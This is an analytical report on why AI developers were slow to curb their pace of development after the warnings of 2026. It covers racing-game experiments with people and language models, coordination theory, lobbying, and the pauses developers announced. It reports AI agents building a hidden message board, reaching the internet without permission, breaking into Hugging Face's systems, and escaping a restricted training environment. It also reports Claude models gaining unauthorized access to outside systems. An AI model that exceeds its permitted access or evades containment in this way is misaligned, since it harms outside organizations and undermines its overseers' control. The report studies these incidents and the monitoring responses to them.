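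The researchers recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and analyzed the choices of 338. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The data did not support the researchers' predictions that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, or that their general attitude to risk would matter.

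Other patterns emerged when the researchers looked at how each race unfolded:

- **The opponent's last move** had the clearest effect. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after an unsafe move by the opponent as after a safe one.
- **Early choices** tended to persist. Players who began with an unsafe move made more unsafe moves later, but this link was weak once the analysis allowed for how the race had gone.
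- **Falling behind** mattered in some situations. If both players had just played safe, each step behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. After a player's own unsafe move, this effect disappeared or even reversed.

The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance, and a player's moves and position influence each other throughout a race, so the patterns do not prove cause and effect.

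Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put language models through the same race. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. People chose it 56% of the time, but they varied far more than the copies of any one model. The human players showed all eleven common patterns of play, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's games fell into three.

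The models also differed in what influenced their choices. An opponent's last move was the best predictor of what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do next, but it predicted little about GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race. Describing a company's executive as risk-seeking instead of cautious in the prompt raised a model's rate of unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. With three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano played unsafely 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84%, 87% and 84% of the time. Neither model's rate rose steadily with more players as the theories of competition predict, although the payoffs also changed with the number of players.

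It is unclear how well language models understand such a game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time. A line of description can also nearly reverse a model's choices, so these results are weak evidence of how companies behave.

The human experiment is more useful for separating incentives from information. Both players knew the exact risk and saw every move the other made, so ignorance of the danger or of the rival's past moves cannot explain their unsafe choices, though they could still be unsure what the other would do next. Behavior did not visibly differ between players facing a 60% risk and those facing a 90% risk. This comparison resembles a shared warning that everyone believes, but the groups were separate and nobody learned of a higher risk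 during a race.

The players competed for a bonus of a few pounds, had two minutes for each decision and could not talk to each other, whereas executives at AI companies deliberate for months, answer to investors and can negotiate. Each player's risk also affected only that player, so the game has no externality like the one in Gan's model. The experiment shows that a contest can keep people racing when they have good information, but we cannot infer from it how strong that effect is at an AI developer.

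### Whether developers want a slowdown

All these explanations depend on developers preferring a slower race if everyone joined. Some skeptics doubt that they do. These skeptics argue that a company that wanted collective restraint but could not slow down alone would go as fast as it could while lobbying governments to slow everyone down, so developers who do not lobby for this probably do not want it. They add that developers would themselves suffer much of the harm from a disaster, so their private interests may be close to everyone else's. Others usually reply that many leaders would like a year or two for safety testing before building the most powerful systems, even though they would oppose a permanent ban.

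The claim about lobbying became harder to defend in the summer of 2026. According to Axios, Altman said in July that he had discussed the "need" to slow development with White House officials, and that OpenAI had helped word the staff statement calling for tools to slow it. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes Anthropic endorsing the statement as a company. NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) reports that by September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had said they supported slowing down, though they had no common plan.

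The evidence from paid lobbying is less clear. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) counts about $7.5 million in federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026) puts the total at nearly $6 million and lists what the companies lobbied on. OpenAI's topics included safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, which could make coordination easier. Anthropic's included export controls, which would slow foreign rivals. Neither list mentions a general limit on the pace of development. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused technology companies of saying one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits.

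A company can support a common limit on speed and oppose an audit law without contradicting itself, for example if it thinks the law would burden it without slowing its rivals. But opposition to audits suggests that a slowdown would be hard to verify.

Katja Grace argues nearly the opposite of the skeptics. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) points out that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk, and asks what stops four such powerful people from arranging a pause. If coordination is that easy for them, their failure to achieve it suggests that they do not want it enough. The events of September seem to partly support this, since five leaders agreed publicly but did not present a plan.

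But these leaders do not control everything a pause would require. Their positions depend on investors who expect progress, and governments can refuse to help. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. President Trump also opposed a slowdown. Smaller developers have their own reason to refuse. David Bellamy, a research scientist at the Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that its model is about six months behind the leading developers' best models. He told NPR that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. Gan's common rule avoids this objection only because its three developers start out even, so slowing together leaves each with the same chance at the prize.

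Leaders could also want a slowdown for reasons unrelated to danger. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI may want one because they are spending money so fast. That motive might fade once the companies raised more money.

### Telling incentives from information

Developers could keep the same pace after a warning for any of three reasons. Each may do better by racing whatever its rivals do, as in the first column of the two-developer example. They may prefer to slow down together but doubt that their rivals are worried. Or each may know that the others are worried but still expect them to race. Events that change only one of these factors can help to distinguish the three cases.

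| What happens | Racing pays whatever rivals do | Developers doubt that rivals are worried | Developers know rivals are worried but expect them to race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every developer's worry becomes common knowledge | the pace stays the same | the pace can fall | the pace stays the same unless expectations change too |
| A rival verifiably slows down | the others race on | the others slow down | the others slow down |
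| An enforced limit binds everyone | the pace falls, but each would gain by cheating | the pace falls and few want to cheat | the pace falls and few want to cheat |

An event that creates common knowledge without adding evidence of danger should change developers' pace only if a lack of information was the obstacle. If the pace doesn't change, incentives may be the reason, but developers may also still expect each other to race. Watching how they respond to a rival's verified slowdown would help distinguish these explanations.

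The July 2026 staff statement and the leaders' public agreement in September are better tests than the July break-in. They made it much clearer who was worried but contained little new evidence about the danger. The break-in showed developers that the danger was greater and also let them see each other's alarm, so a slowdown afterward would fit either explanation.

Changes in the reward for finishing first could also show whether incentives cause the delay. If customers could switch easily to whichever model was best, finishing first would matter less, even if developers learned nothing new about the danger or each other. In Gan's calibration, making the contest half as decisive lengthens the takeoff period from 18 months to 29. If the real pace did not respond to such a change, that would be evidence against the contest as the main cause of the delay.

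## What developers did after the warnings of 2026

Developers responded to the warnings of 2026 with statements, safety measures such as closer monitoring, and sometimes a change of pace. These responses are easy to confuse because developers called all three "pacing". A new safety measure ends the delay in responding to a warning, but the pace of development changes only when a developer postpones or cancels training or a release.

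### Commitments that depend on rivals

Some developers had said in advance how their rivals' conduct would affect their own safety rules. In February, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). By June, it said only that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

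The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its rules for models with dangerous capabilities, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not add much to the overall danger. Under Google DeepMind's vaguer Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, the company's use of its own protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided in August to revise its framework, so its clause may not last.

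Such clauses raise a problem similar to the matching problem in the two-developer example. If every developer promises to do what the others do, either joint restraint or joint racing can last, and the promises don't move developers from one to the other.

OpenAI had also made a commitment that did not depend on what rivals did. If a model reached the "Critical" level of a dangerous capability, the company would pause development until it had worked out better safeguards, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI acted on this commitment in August.

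### A breach, a pause and a letter

Only OpenAI could see the first warning of the July breach. In late May, one of its teams noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On July 5, the security team responded to an outage that agents had caused. The team closed some of the gaps and let cybersecurity tests resume, but the people leading the response did not know about the message board. Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 10 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and said publicly on July 21 that its models were responsible.

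The private signal was therefore at least seven weeks old by the time OpenAI's leaders understood it. Economic models of delay usually treat each company as a single decision-maker, but here the information got stuck inside one company. This resembles the limited attention of managers in Woodford's model. Lack of attention may not have been the only problem, however. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a September 29 New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

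Once OpenAI understood the breach, it immediately stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then restarted them one by one under new controls. By the end of July, Altman was saying that the company had paused training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would increase the computing needed to run the monitored models by about 20%. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

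The breach was not the only reason for the pause. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model that had played no part in the breach. It said it would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company later told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically," although the breach had made them more urgent. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) describes the slowdown as possibly the first public case of a developer holding back a model specifically because of its hacking abilities.

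The breach also led other developers to disclose incidents. Anthropic reviewed its own evaluations in July and found three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In August it paused some cyber tests and high-risk training environments, and later resumed most of the training with stronger monitoring and isolation, according to *Axios* (2026), a Russian-language summary by Report. Meta also disclosed an incident. OpenAI's rivals therefore had signs of the problem from their own models as well as OpenAI's account of it.

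The staff statement "Pacing the Frontier" appeared on July 28, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. By the count that Mowshowitz quotes, its signers made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, and SpaceXAI was absent.

The signers wanted the tools for a slowdown but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI endorsed the statement but wrote that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future." In July, then, many worried people inside the companies did not yet think the danger justified slowing down. This view, rather than doubts about rivals, may explain part of the delay that summer.

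### Nine hours in September

Amodei went further on September 12 by calling for a slowdown. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, and that the July breach had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He also argued that every frontier developer should act as if the breach had happened to it.

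Others had given similar warnings that week. Pachocki wrote on September 6 that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Two days later, according to Axios, Jacob Coxon announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives.

Berkowitz (2026) gives the times of the replies in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Amodei published at 10 a.m. Eastern time. Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. Hassabis wrote at 7 p.m. that the direction was correct, though the details needed work.

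They could reply so fast partly because they had already been thinking about the issue. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry body that would test models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown, and Musk had suggested that competitors review each other's models, according to Business Standard. Altman said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks, quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

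The four leaders did not all mean the same thing by a slower pace. Amodei wanted to limit the rate of progress without halting training. Altman expected progress to remain rapid but "slower than it otherwise could be," because safety work has significant costs, the Los Angeles Times reported. Musk said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. If developers took Musk's approach, they would keep racing in private, like the cheaters in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

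Outsiders noticed that no developer had yet acted. That evening David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, people would know that the calls for a slowdown were an attempt to shape regulation in their own favor or an election-season ploy.

### From promises to practice

Anthropic took about a month to start carrying out its promise on outside evaluators. By October 15, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic could not veto their findings but could require narrow redactions, which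 METR could challenge in public. Two other evaluators had less access, and one, SecureBio, needed approval to publish.

Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Mowshowitz wrote in December that letting evaluators in was useful, but that the companies were not giving them the full employee-like access they had promised. He thought the companies held back to protect trade secrets, even if they meant well. The companies thus kept their promise in part, Anthropic more visibly than OpenAI.

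The next promise came from a larger group. On September 29, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of controls:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
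2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The accord is voluntary and, as Gan objects, does not limit the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding." Amodei told reporters it was only a start, while Sacks presented it as companies accepting responsibility for safety. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set common standards. These meetings could help each signer learn how worried the others are, even though antitrust law restricts what they can agree on.

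On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). With shared alerts, rivals would learn of private signals sooner than they do under current reporting laws. But the signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

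Two more proposals followed on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and would require proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. It also proposed measuring capability partly by perplexity. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that OpenAI did not say who would check these limits or what would happen to a developer that broke them.

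A few hours earlier, Amodei (2026) had proposed setting the limits by law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Public agencies or licensed outsiders could block training or deployment, and developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Amodei still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

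### Changes to training and releases

Some developers changed their plans. Tech Trenches, a critic, provides the most detailed list of Anthropic's releases, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports the company's latest delays. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) covers OpenAI's decision about Astra's successor, relying on the Wall Street Journal.

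| Developer | What it postponed or stopped | When and for how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | release of Claude Mythos | February to June |
| OpenAI | reinforcement learning on models intended for release | two weeks in the summer |
| OpenAI | its largest planned reinforcement learning run | still on hold on August 26 |
| OpenAI | some work on Astra | from August 7; released September 3 |
| OpenAI | training and evaluation of its most capable models | from late September |
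| OpenAI | release of Astra's successor, after worse safety tests | dropped in late September |
| Anthropic | pretraining of its next model | at least six weeks, from November to January |
| Anthropic | use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days, from November 30 |

OpenAI's September pause was its second in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The company linked it to a model's escape from a restricted training environment, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* dates to September 20. OpenAI later wrote that the pause had come "at a real competitive cost." Anthropic said that no incident prompted its own delay in pretraining. It used the time to move staff to security and monitoring, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.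 It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general releases of new ones.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not seem to have announced any comparable halt or delay.

Developers went ahead with other plans. OpenAI released Astra less than four weeks after slowing work on it, though it limited access because of the model's hacking abilities (Fortune, 2026). On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI presented a range of products meant to make AI more independent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. In early November, The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* cited a Washington Post report that leading companies had continued to release advanced models despite their calls to slow down.

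There is little sign that developers cut their spending. In late September OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding. That month Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of its research and development computing power had recently gone to safety, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Without an earlier figure, we can't tell whether that share was rising. Past spending limits how quickly the pace of progress can change. Pachocki attributed OpenAI's faster progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

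These delays may have slowed progress but still left it faster than it was before AI helped with the work. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. A developer that works at double speed but stops completely for six weeks of the year still makes as much progress in the other 46 weeks as it once made in 92. Anthropic's delay affected only one stage of one model's training, so it probably slowed progress less than a complete stop would have.

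The 14-day rule has a similar limitation. Opus 5.5 and the November models came out 48 days apart. If new frontier models arrived every 48 days, the rule would keep the newest one out of capability research 29% of the time, and researchers could still use the previous one. A 60-day wait would always keep researchers at least one model behind.

Altman's promise to go slower than OpenAI otherwise could is hard to check, because outsiders can see how fast a developer moves but not how fast it would have moved without the restraint.

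### How long each step took

The table shows the time from each warning to the first known response of each kind. Anthropic's August halt counts as a safety measure because it covered only some tests and training environments. "Up to" marks cases where the public record gives only the latest possible date.

| Developer and warning | Public statement | Safety measure | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
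| OpenAI: its staff notice unauthorized activity in late May | 7–8 weeks | 5–6 weeks | up to 9 weeks |
| OpenAI: the alert of July 19 | 2 days | same day | up to 10 days |
| OpenAI: its finding about Astra on August 7 | same day | up to 11 days | same day |
| OpenAI: the escape of September 20 | up to 1 week | up to 1 week | up to 1 week |
| Anthropic: OpenAI's disclosure of July 21 | 1 week | 2–6 weeks | up to 14 weeks |
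| Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI: the same disclosure | 7–8 weeks | promised after 10 weeks | none announced |

Anthropic's 14 weeks end on October 26, when it disclosed the pretraining delay in its share prospectus. If the company decided on the delay after Amodei's essay, it postponed a training run within 44 days of calling for a slowdown. For Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, the statement is their leaders' agreement with the essay, and the promise is the White House accord.

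OpenAI responded to its own problems within days once its leaders knew about them. Other developers took weeks or months to respond to the same breach, or did not respond at all. A developer whose models have escaped has to repair its systems whatever its rivals believe, so OpenAI's speed is not evidence that it had stopped worrying about its rivals. For Astra, it also had a written rule specifying when to stop. If developers followed Amodei's request that everyone act as if the breach had happened to them, the gap in response times between the first four rows and the last two would close.

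### Which explanations fit

The September agreement was a fairly good test of whether slowly changing beliefs about rivals were holding developers back, because it mainly revealed who was worried. If the four leaders had hesitated mostly because they doubted each other's worry, all four companies should have found it easier to slow down afterward. Anthropic's delay fits this prediction. OpenAI's September pause fits less well, because it followed a new escape. The other two companies announced no slowdown, which suggests that shared worry was not enough. But the leaders had never settled who would slow down or by how much, so they could have been sure of each other's worry and still unsure of each other's plans.

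The idea that developers wait for one another fits their statements better than their actions. For weeks the leaders had mostly treated slowing down as something for the future. Then one spoke, and three others followed within nine hours, much like the wave of departures in Murto and Välimäki's model. OpenAI's two-week pause that summer did not set off a similar wave of training pauses. It was already over when the company published the details on August 18, so rivals had little left to match.

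OpenAI itself complained in November that it was making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards." But rivals learned of OpenAI's and Anthropic's halts within weeks. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, delays that short prolong a race only a little if each developer trusts the other to follow. It may be harder to check whether a partial slowdown is real and how long it will last.

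Distrust of the warning explains little of what happened after July, because METR and Redwood Research investigated the breach independently, and Anthropic and Meta found similar failures of their own. Distrust could matter more for evidence that remains private. According to Report, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in late September. Many of these were undisclosed, so rivals could not assess them.

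Incentives alone could explain why most delays lasted weeks and releases continued steadily. In October, according to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. Developers with that much to lose might accept short delays and refuse long ones. But successful pacing would look much the same from outside, since a developer that pauses to improve its safeguards should resume once they are good enough. To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether the developer had decided in advance what conditions it had to meet before resuming, and whether anyone else had checked that it met them. OpenAI and Anthropic both decided for themselves when they were ready.

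Each of these explanations rests on a few cases at most. Only two developers are known to have changed their pace, and they did so in the same year as public resignations, the run-up to an election, Anthropic's preparations to sell shares and pressure in Congress for tougher laws. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it did not choose. There is too little evidence to tell which of these pressures mattered most.

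### Governments and China

Even developers that trusted each other completely would have faced opposition from the White House. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that Trump rejected Amodei's proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins." His administration could have given developers legal protection for a joint limit or made one binding, but instead it offered them an accord under which they would police themselves.

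During the summer, the same administration had made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls, and had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Nolan reports. Because the government caused some of the year's slower releases, those delays are not evidence of what developers believed. They do show that the government could hold back more than one developer, though it restricted access to finished models and not the development of new ones.

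Competition with China also limits how long American developers can delay. Amodei wrote that democratic countries can slow down only by as much as their companies lead China's, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. This limit applies however well American developers know each other's views. But even a lead of a few months would allow delays of two to six weeks, so competition with China does not explain why the delays of 2026 were so short, or why some developers announced none. It matters more for the extra year or two that Amodei hoped to gain, which could use up the whole lead.

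A longer slowdown would probably need China's agreement, and the first reaction was hostile. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. The accusation had some basis, since in his essay he called for cooperation but also supported keeping advanced chips out of China. In September, the White House and Beijing set up a hotline for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The two governments could use it to warn each other, but it doesn't commit either of them to slow down.
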